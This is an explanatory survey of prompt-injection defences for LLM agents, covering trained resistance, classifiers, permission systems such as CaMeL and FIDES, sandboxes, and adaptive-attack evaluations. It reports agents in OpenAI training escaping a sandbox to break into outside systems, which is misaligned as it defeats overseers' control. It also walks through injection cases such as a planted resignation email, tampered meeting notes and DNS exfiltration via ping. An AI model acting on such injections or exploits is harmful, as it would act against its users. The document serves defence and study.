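A chatbot may take orders from both its developer and its user, so a strict division into instructions and data doesn't suit it. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks the sources of text, with the developer's system message first, then the user's message, then the model's own output, and tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits the higher ones. A chatbot set up to sell cars, for example, should speak Spanish if a user asks, but shouldn't agree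 to sell a car for $1.

The training needed examples of instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and of instructions that conflict with them. For the first kind, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it hadn't seen them, or to refuse if it couldn't continue.

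They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. To produce realistic attacks, they trained a second model through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded this second model for injections that confused the first.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63 percent better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also refused some harmless requests, a problem the researchers expected more training data to fix.

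OpenAI's Harmony format still uses the ranking from that experiment in its five roles. Researchers are still refining the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method with five ranks that penalises a model more for breaking a platform's safety rules than for minor violations.

The better a model learns the ranking, the more damage a wrong label can do. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to any text that software puts under a privileged tag. If an application filed a stranger's email under the user's role, the training would make the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in that email.

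### SecAlign's training pairs

StruQ trained its model only to give the right answer. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too weak because a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, so making the right answer more likely may barely reduce the probability of a particular wrong one. SecAlign therefore shows the model both a right and a wrong answer and trains it to prefer the right one.

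In one training pair, the instruction is to write a Python function that performs the task in the data. The data contains a request to determine whether a number is prime, followed by a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is a function that tests for prime numbers, and the rejected one is that dinosaurs are extinct.

A short program can build such pairs from any public collection of instructions and answers, so nobody has to write attacks or judge answers by hand. The program attaches one example's question to another example's data and uses the correct answer to the borrowed question as the rejected answer.

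SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, an existing method for training a model on pairs like these. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ] − β log[ π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here x is the input, including the injected question, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. Each fraction measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 here, sets how strongly the changes count.

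At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training leaves the preferred answer as likely as before and makes the rejected one e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times less likely, the loss falls to −log σ(3), or about 0.05. Such large factors are normal because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

On Llama 3 8B, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97 percent of the time without a defence, 45 percent with StruQ and 8 percent with SecAlign. The model had seen only simple injections in training, so this was evidence that the defence generalised to stronger attacks. But the test was narrow, because it involved no tools and counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with the word "Hacked". The later 70-billion-parameter version is the model that often sent emails when the user had asked only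 for a summary.

### Rotating the data

The methods described so far represent a token with the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues based their inseparability theorem on this shared embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) removes it with a small change to the model's design.

The application labels each piece of text as instruction or data. ASIDE leaves the vectors of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in each data vector two at a time and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the relations between data words, so the model can reuse what it has already learned about those words. An attacker can't prevent the rotation from inside a document, because the application assigns the labels.

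The model then needs some training to use the new vectors. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks. Compared with the same models in their usual design, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Qwen3 8B's score rose from 45.3 to 71.4 percent. Usefulness mostly stayed about the same, although Mistral followed fewer of the probes placed among its instructions.

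The effect on attacks was smaller and less consistent. On one benchmark of commands hidden in text, the average success rate across six models fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. On another, which included fake answers, it fell only from 45.6 to 28.1 percent, and Llama 2 7B hardly improved. When the researchers gave the injected words ordinary instruction vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed almost twice as many injections, which is good evidence that the rotation itself was helping.

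They also trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data using only the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifier was right every time from the first layer. In the ordinary model, it became reliable only after several layers. This counts against Pant and colleagues' assumption that the later vectors overlap heavily, at least for text that nobody has adapted to fool the model. An ordinary model's vectors may often contain information about a token's role that the model fails to act on.

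### Attention gates

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) changes a later step, where the model decides how much each token should influence the next one. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this weighing separately. Some mainly copy text, for example, while others help the model follow instructions. The method lets each head learn how much attention to pay to outside text.

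The application labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the message format. Each head has a small table of gates, one for each combination of labels. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention from one kind of token to another, after which the head rescales its weights to add up to 1. In the paper's notation, the head's weights become

softmax( qKᵀ/√d + log σ(g) )

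The first term is the usual attention calculation, and σ(g) is the gate. Softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, so adding the logarithm of the gate inside it multiplies each weight by its gate before rescaling. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. If the gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.05. After rescaling, the request gets 91 percent of the attention and the command 9 percent. Other heads can still attend to the document normally, so the model can still summarise it.

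Training adjusts only the gates. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, with nine gates per head, so training adjusts 46,080 numbers, whereas SecAlign adjusts 349 million. Shilov and colleagues used SecAlign's training data and loss function, so the two methods can be compared fairly directly. AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in the table, are sets of simulated agent tasks with commands injected into the tool results.

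| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDyn: successful attacks | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed without attacks | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| School maths problems, after one worked example | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |

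The gates stopped slightly more attacks than SecAlign, but agents using them completed fewer tasks. The gates' advantage in stopping attacks was larger against an attacker that had trained on the defended models. On the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the best such attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time without a defence, 85 percent against SecAlign and 10 percent against the gates.

SecAlign collapsed on the maths problems because the model often answered the worked example and ignored the real question. In a longer conversation, it wrote a recipe for Pad Thai, and the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. It replied, "Now, let's get back to cooking", and continued the recipe. It seems to have learned to follow the first instruction and treat later ones as data, which works on its training examples but not in a conversation. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training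 examples might prevent this. They argue that the gates avoided the shortcut because they can change so little of the model.

ASIDE did worst in this comparison. After ASIDE training, GPT-OSS-20B lost almost all its ability to call tools and completed only 10 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. The team included three of ASIDE's inventors, but it tested only one adaptation of the method. ASIDE's original tests had covered only single requests without tools. It remains unclear whether the rotation or the narrow training data caused the failure.

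The gates can make a model less likely to warn users about injections. When GPT-OSS-20B summarised emails containing injections, it warned the user about 11 percent of them without the gates and 3 percent with the gates on. A minority of heads had learned to attend more to outside text, and switching on only their gates raised the rate to 28 percent, so a future version might both resist injections and report them. The method also depends on somebody else deciding which text to trust, and it does not suit tasks in which the agent should follow outside instructions, such as installing software from a guide.

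### Training against an automated attacker

A model that has learned to resist last year's injections may fail against new ones, so OpenAI also automates the search for attacks. For the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, it used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the actions and private reasoning the agent would produce. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again several times before submitting a final version. Successful attacks earn a reward, so the attacker improves over time. OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, will keep its attacker ahead of outside attackers.

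In an example from OpenAI, an attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently beat it and releases the new version to all users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and it can use attacks by real criminals in the same process. GPT-Red, which later found the self-replicating prompts, is part of the same programme of automated attack and retraining.

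The approach has a clear advantage over fixed training data like SecAlign's, because the attacks get harder as the defence improves. OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. But the company did not publish attack success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

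Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for defense as well. It plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. It also employs human attackers, and says they consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

### Classifiers and antivirus signatures

A classifier is a separate model that checks text for injections, usually before the main model acts on it. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. When Prompt Shields detects an attack, the application has to block the text or respond in another way. Microsoft's researchers have also built TaskTracker, which examines the main model's internal activity for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task.

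Anthropic scans all untrusted content that its browser agent reads, including images and deceptive buttons. Its figures suggest that the quality of these safeguards matters a great deal. In a 2025 test with an attacker that made 100 attempts in each setting, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards beyond the model's own training. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 percent, and the improved ones to 1.4 percent. The improvements included better classifiers and a better response to detected attacks, and Anthropic did not separate their effects.

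Companies maintain classifiers much as they maintained the antivirus scanners of the 1990s. They collect known attacks, update the detector and release the new version, while attackers look for something it misses. Classifiers handle variation better. They can recognise a reworded command they have never seen, whereas a small change to a macro virus could defeat a scanner's signature.

A classifier retrained on new attacks may stop detecting old ones, so a company has to test it on both after retraining. Virus signatures don't have this drawback, because a signature that catches a file today will still catch the same file next year.

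The more serious problem with the comparison is that the two detectors have to decide different things. Code that copies itself into other documents and deletes files is malicious whoever sent it, so a scanner can often judge a macro from its contents. But a sentence, like the request to forward sales figures, may be harmless or malicious depending on who wrote it. Outside documents also contain many legitimate instructions to human readers, such as a request to confirm a meeting, and a classifier that flagged them all would make an email assistant useless.

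The shift towards social engineering that OpenAI reported in March 2026 makes this harder. A classifier could use evidence beyond the words, such as the sender and the user's request, but it would then need much of the same judgement as the model it protects.

Microsoft calls classifiers and spotlighting "probabilistic" defences because they lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling one out. It prefers "deterministic" defences where possible, because these can guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the model follows the injected command.

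## The view that permissions must be enforced outside the model

Microsoft advises developers to assume that a prompt injection can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do. People who take this view assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model. They use ordinary software to limit the damage instead of waiting for models that reliably resist injections.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security companies, compares the model to a program on an ordinary computer. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the program has permission and refuses if it doesn't, so security doesn't depend on the program's good behaviour. Engineers have called the component that does this a reference monitor since the 1970s. It must check every action, and the program must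 have no way to alter or bypass it. In an agent, the reference monitor would check each tool call before it ran, whether the call came from the user's request, a mistake by the model or an injection.

The paper applies this idea to 11 attacks on real products, including SpAIware, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In all 11, information reached somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent had permissions it did not need. This gives only limited support to enforcing permissions outside the model, because it is easier to identify the missing restriction after an attack than to choose the right one beforehand.

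### The altered meeting notes

An example from Google DeepMind's paper on CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, shows what the different restrictions can do. A user asks an assistant to send Bob, a colleague, the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes, which are in a shared file. The assistant can read the user's files and mailbox, and it can send email. Willison (2025) explains CaMeL in detail in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

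Suppose that an attacker can edit the notes and tampers with them in one of three ways:

- The attacker adds an instruction to find password-reset emails and forward them to an outside address.
- The attacker replaces Bob's address with another one.
- The attacker replaces the document's name with that of a confidential salary list.

An ordinary agent reads the notes into the same context as the user's request before deciding what to do, so any of these attacks can work. Only the added instruction is a command. A model that ignored every injected command would still send the document to a wrong address planted in the notes, because the user told it to use the address there.

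### Three simple rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The assistant in the example has all three. The attacker could not obtain the password resets if the assistant lacked either access to the mailbox or a way to communicate with outsiders.

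The rule is partly for users, who can create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different companies. A single tool can also create it. Willison cites a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes that revealed that code. But the trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison points out. An agent that can delete files can do serious harm without sending anything.

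Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm by replacing the ability to send information out with the ability to "change state or communicate externally", which includes deleting a file or making a payment. An agent may have at most two of the three abilities in one session (a run that starts with a fresh context). If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the developer must provide another reliable check.

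For the meeting notes, a developer could let the assistant read only files that trusted people can edit, or let it send email only to known recipients. Removing its access to private data would be pointless, since the task is to send a private document. Meta also allows an agent to change its abilities during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening any internal systems.

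The Rule of Two is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It would let a research assistant with no access to private data browse the web and fill in forms on any site, even though an injection could still make the assistant post spam.

David C recommends a simpler rule, which he takes from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. If an outside contractor can edit the meeting notes, then once the assistant opens them, it should be able to do only what the contractor may do. This would stop all three attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from sending Bob his document unless the contractor was allowed to send it.

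*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares three agents that each read an untrusted email and a secret, but lose the ability to send messages at different points. If the agent loses this ability after reading both, an injected command can make it send the secret before then. If it loses the ability after reading the email but before reading the secret, the command can still make it send anything private that was already in its memory. Only an agent that loses the ability before reading the email is safe.

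### Two models and a controller

The three rules protect the assistant mainly by preventing it from completing its task. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two language models so that an assistant could read untrusted text and still act afterwards. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

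In the meeting-notes example, the system would work like this:

1. The privileged model requests the notes. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name, $NOTES. It gives the privileged model only this name.
2. The privileged model requests the document's name and Bob's address from $NOTES. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores its answers as $DOCUMENT and $ADDRESS.
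3. The privileged model requests an email to $ADDRESS with $DOCUMENT attached. The controller replaces the names with the real values and sends the email.

The instruction to forward password resets now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search the mailbox or send anything. The privileged model never receives the instruction, so it can't follow it.

The controller must not pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, because that text could contain another injection. Willison makes an exception for answers that software can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

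The pattern does not protect the address. The controller puts whatever is in $ADDRESS into the email without checking whether it is Bob's. An attacker who can't alter the address line can add an instruction elsewhere in the notes that gets the quarantined model to return a different address. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with pointing out this flaw. In 2023 he had already called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

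### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers from universities and companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft collected several designs of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). Their starting principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They don't think a general-purpose agent built on today's models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns restricts what an agent can do.

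| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | The details of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
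| Dual LLM | Willison's two models and controller | The values the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The lookup that the request produced |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce or the dual LLM pattern for screening CVs. If a separate model reads each CV, a sentence hidden in one could improve that candidate's result but could not affect the other candidates or trigger any email.

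Plan-then-execute is the simplest pattern that suits the meeting notes. Before opening them, the model commits to four steps: read the notes, find the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it. The software blocks any other step, so the injected instruction can't add a search for password resets.

The plan can't include Bob's address, however, because the model hasn't read it yet. It can only specify that the address will come from the notes. The attacker therefore can't change the order of the steps, but could change the values used in them. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, the plan would have included it, and the attacker could have changed only the email's contents.

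A fixed list of commands can also allow more than the developer expects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still combine them to move confidential files to a public network drive.

### How CaMeL checks the address

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds the missing check. According to Willison, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the meeting notes, the program might look like this:

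```
notes = read_file("Meeting notes")
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("Where should it go?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=fetch_file(name))
```

A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. It tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. It also tracks how values derive from one another, so it treats the address, which came from the notes, as no more trustworthy than they are. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

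An email policy might let the interpreter send a document to anyone on the user's list of known contacts, but require it to ask the user before sending to any other address. An attacker who has replaced Bob's address with an unknown one then can't get the document without the user's approval. The interpreter doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it applies the same policy to every address.

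The check can block only what the policy forbids. If the attacker is one of the user's known contacts, such as the contractor who edits the notes, the system sends the attacker the document without asking the user. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden on users. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such rules himself.

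CaMeL can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has an easier job than the one that writes the program, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the larger model then never sees the notes.

### Information-flow labels and FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a computer security method that labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves through a system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version for agents. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which records whether it is public or secret.

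When the system combines several pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

label(result) = label₁ ⊔ label₂ ⊔ … ⊔ labelₙ

The join operation, written ⊔, combines the labels. A result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. If the assistant combines the user's trusted, public request with an untrusted, secret page of notes, the output is untrusted and secret.

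FIDES can also replace "public" and "secret" with a list of the people who may read each item. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Ana, Bob and Dan may read a contract. Only Ana and Bob are on both lists, so only they may read a summary of the two documents.

These labels support two policies. One allows an action with consequences only if both the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data. The other, a confidentiality policy, allows information to go only to people who have the right to read it. The confidentiality policy alone would not stop an injection, since an attacker could still trigger emails to people allowed to read them. It would limit the harm, because the attacker could not send the contract to an outsider.

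Language models make the labels hard to use. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Once the assistant has read one untrusted paragraph, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and FIDES would block every consequential action from then on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, because every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer help.

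FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions. As in Willison's pattern, it stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. But it hides data only if the data would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. In an email, for example, a sender's address that the mail system has verified could stay visible while the body goes into a variable.

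A policy can then treat the parts of an email differently. Costa and colleagues suggest one that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message. In the meeting-notes example, this policy blocks the email whether or not anyone has tampered with the notes, because Bob's real address is just as untrusted as a false one. The assistant could legitimately avoid the block by asking the user for the address or looking it up in a staff directory that only administrators can edit.

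Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. Suppose a user asks for a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model check the email and restrict its output to yes or no. That output is still untrusted, but one bit is too little to hold an injected command, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

The same technique could help with the document Bob wanted. If the quarantined model had to choose one of eight files that Bob may already read, its answer would carry three bits. An attacker could make it choose the wrong file, but not the salary list. The planner that Costa and colleagues tested did not restrict answers this way, but no genuine attack in their benchmark succeeded when its policies were on.

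The table compares how the designs handle the three kinds of tampering. The entries for CaMeL and FIDES apply when they have the email policies described above and also check who may read each document.

| Design | Added instruction | Replaced address | Replaced document name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| Fixed plan or two-model pattern | Fails | Works | Works |
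| CaMeL | Fails | Needs the user's approval, unless the new address is a known contact | Works only if Bob may read the new document |
| FIDES | Fails | Fails, but so does Bob's real address | Fails, because Bob's address in the notes is untrusted. With an address from the staff directory, works only if Bob may read the new document |

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers can now use FIDES without building their own system for tracking labels.

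An agent that saves information for later also has to save the labels on it. Otherwise an injected sentence could enter its memory as untrusted text and later be read back as the user's own preference, much as happened with SpAIware. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that keeps the labels on saved results from one request to the next and works out a complete plan before any tool runs.

### Sandboxes and network limits

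According to Microsoft, most agents in use in 2026 relied on a warning in the system prompt or on a homemade list of permitted actions. Enforcement outside the model usually takes a simpler form than CaMeL or FIDES, such as a sandbox. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and connections, so it cannot affect the rest of the computer.

The agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session, according to the security company Sophos. OpenClaw's documentation, which Sophos quotes, warns that this is "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits the damage when the model does something foolish. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend using a sandbox to run any code written by an agent that analyses databases. The code then can't damage a company's live systems, but the agent's answer can still reveal confidential data.

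A sandbox would give little protection in the meeting notes example. The assistant needs the user's files and email, so the sandbox has to include both, and an attacker who controls the assistant can use them too. Sandboxes work better for an agent that needs little access, such as a research assistant that browses the web without being logged in to any of the user's accounts.

Network limits restrict where an agent can send information. The strictest allow only destinations on an approved list. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it builds itself. Otherwise, an attacker could get the assistant to add private data to an address, and opening the page would send the data out. Microsoft blocked a similar leak in Copilot that used an image address containing the stolen data, and then blocked some untrusted links as well.

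Such limits fail if they overlook a way to send data out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it ran the command "ping" without asking. Ping tests whether another computer responds, but it first has to look up that computer's name, and the lookup can reach a server that the attacker controls. An injected instruction could make the agent put a password or key into the name, and the lookup would then send it to the attacker.

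A more serious failure occurred during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when some of the models' usual safeguards were off. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could download software through a shared service. They discovered that the service could make other requests for them, and used it to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This was not a prompt injection, because no outside attacker was directing the agents, but an agent following an attacker's instructions might also escape such a sandbox.

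*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to poor implementation, because the shared service was a route that nobody had fully checked. That seems right, and engineers can close such a route once they know about it. But agents need many shared services, and the incident suggests that even a leading AI company has difficulty finding every route.

### Approval requests

Software can require the user's approval when it can't determine whether an action is safe. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft uses this kind of approval where it can't otherwise detect or limit an attack well enough.

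The protection depends on exactly what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an assistant that drafts a reply and needs approval to send it. In one version, the approval allows the next email, whatever it contains. An injected command can use that approval to send private data before the real reply goes out, and the software then blocks the real reply because the approval has been used up. In another version, the approval covers only the exact email the user saw, so the software refuses to send any other. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages might learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

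In the meeting notes example, a request for general permission to send an email would give the user no useful information. If the request showed the address and the document, the user could notice an unfamiliar domain or the words "salary list". This would help less if the user didn't know Bob's address, which may be why they left it to the assistant.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, so even a careful user would approve the email. They add that messages are harder to check through a voice assistant than on a computer. People may also approve requests without reading them, as Willison predicted in 2023.

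### What permissions can't prevent

Enforcement outside the model restricts actions, so it does little to prevent false information in an answer. If the user asks only for a summary of the meeting notes, an injected instruction could get the quarantined model to leave out a decision or report the wrong deadline. The software would have no forbidden action to block, because the user asked for a summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could cause FIDES to produce an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also rejects untrusted text in the message, but this would rule out legitimate summaries of outside documents too.

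Narisetty, Kore and colleagues note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that CaMeL explicitly leaves out attacks of this kind. They expect the problem to grow as people act on more agent-written text. They work for a company that builds agent-security tools based on enforcement outside the model, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

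The Copilot for Word worm halved the figures in a financial report. Labels on untrusted text could have made it harder for the worm to spread. If the report had kept its source's untrusted label, the next assistant would not have treated it as a colleague's reliable work. But the label would not have corrected the figures, and a reader could still have believed them.

Harm within the agent's permissions is also hard to prevent. A company might let an assistant email colleagues without approval because the messages stay inside the company. An attacker could then get the assistant to send a colleague a message from the user's own account, asking them to ignore a security alert. A cap on refunds doesn't stop an agent from paying false claims below the cap.

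*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does not count some of these cases as leaks. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and permissions but never follows injected commands. If a user lets an assistant send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through an injection gains nothing new, because an ordinary request would have worked. This is a sensible way to measure what an injection adds, but an agent can pass the test even if its owner has given it far too much permission.

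For some tasks, outside text has to determine what the agent does. An assistant that adds meetings from email to a calendar must act on what strangers write, and a coding agent may need to follow installation instructions from a website. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a general account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

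The labels can be wrong. Most designs trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious web page gives the attacker's words a trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Even correct labels don't stop every leak. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an agent's choices can also reveal information. Each choice may reveal only one bit, which can still be valuable. If an injection causes the assistant to open a certain web page only when a contract mentions a merger, the page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit, even though no words from the contract leave the company.

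Software can enforce only the rules it is given. "Email only people in the staff directory" is easy to check, but "don't share anything sensitive" is not, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. A language model could translate a user's wishes into precise rules for each task, but it might get them wrong, and an attacker might be able to influence it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists reliable translation of this kind among the open research problems.

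## Does trained resistance hold against attackers who adapt?

Tests of trained resistance have produced evidence for and against it, largely because only some testers let the attacker study the defence and try again.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from a group that includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, and no defence held.

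Many of the original papers tested their defences against a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models. Others used an automated search program such as GCG, but did not adapt it to the defence and gave it little computing power.

The adaptive attackers in the new tests knew how each defence worked. They tried several versions of an attack, scored how close each came to succeeding, revised the best ones and repeated. Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of program to do this. One used the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens, another was a language model that learned through reinforcement learning which attacks scored well, and the third made new attacks from the most successful earlier ones. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method that seemed most likely to work and checked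 the successes by hand.

Two defences that work through the prompt resisted fixed attacks far better than adaptive ones. Spotlighting marks the outside text, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, but the program that bred new attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One common approach was to present the attacker's task as something the assistant had to finish before it could help the user, so repeating the user's request did not help much.

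Trained defences also failed. The 12 included StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, so the finding covers more than warnings in a prompt.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to earlier ones in image recognition, where researchers learned years ago that small variations on known attacks often defeated impressive defences. They think language models are now tested less well than image-recognition systems were a decade ago. Simple programs are better than people at fooling image classifiers, but skilled people are still often better than programs at attacking language models, so a thorough test needs human attackers, who are expensive.

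The study is a limited guide to everyday risk, because the group assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. Cryptographers make the same assumption, but a company running an email assistant has good reason to care about the amount of work. GCG, for example, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. A defence that forces an attacker to do that much work has some value, even if it eventually fails. Some of the attacks also needed access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. These objections apply less to the human competitors, who worked by trial and error.

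The group tested each defence on its own, and most of the defences came from research papers. AI companies now combine several defences and keep retraining their models on new attacks, so the study can't show how well the models of late 2026 resist attackers who adapt.

### Results from 2026

The newest models resist much better than older ones, at least in the tests that companies and their partners have published. In a recent comparison, *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on ones its staff had found in real products. It tried each case five times. The table pairs some models with a newer one from the same company, though the two are not always the same size or type.

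| Company | Earlier model | Attack success | Newer model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

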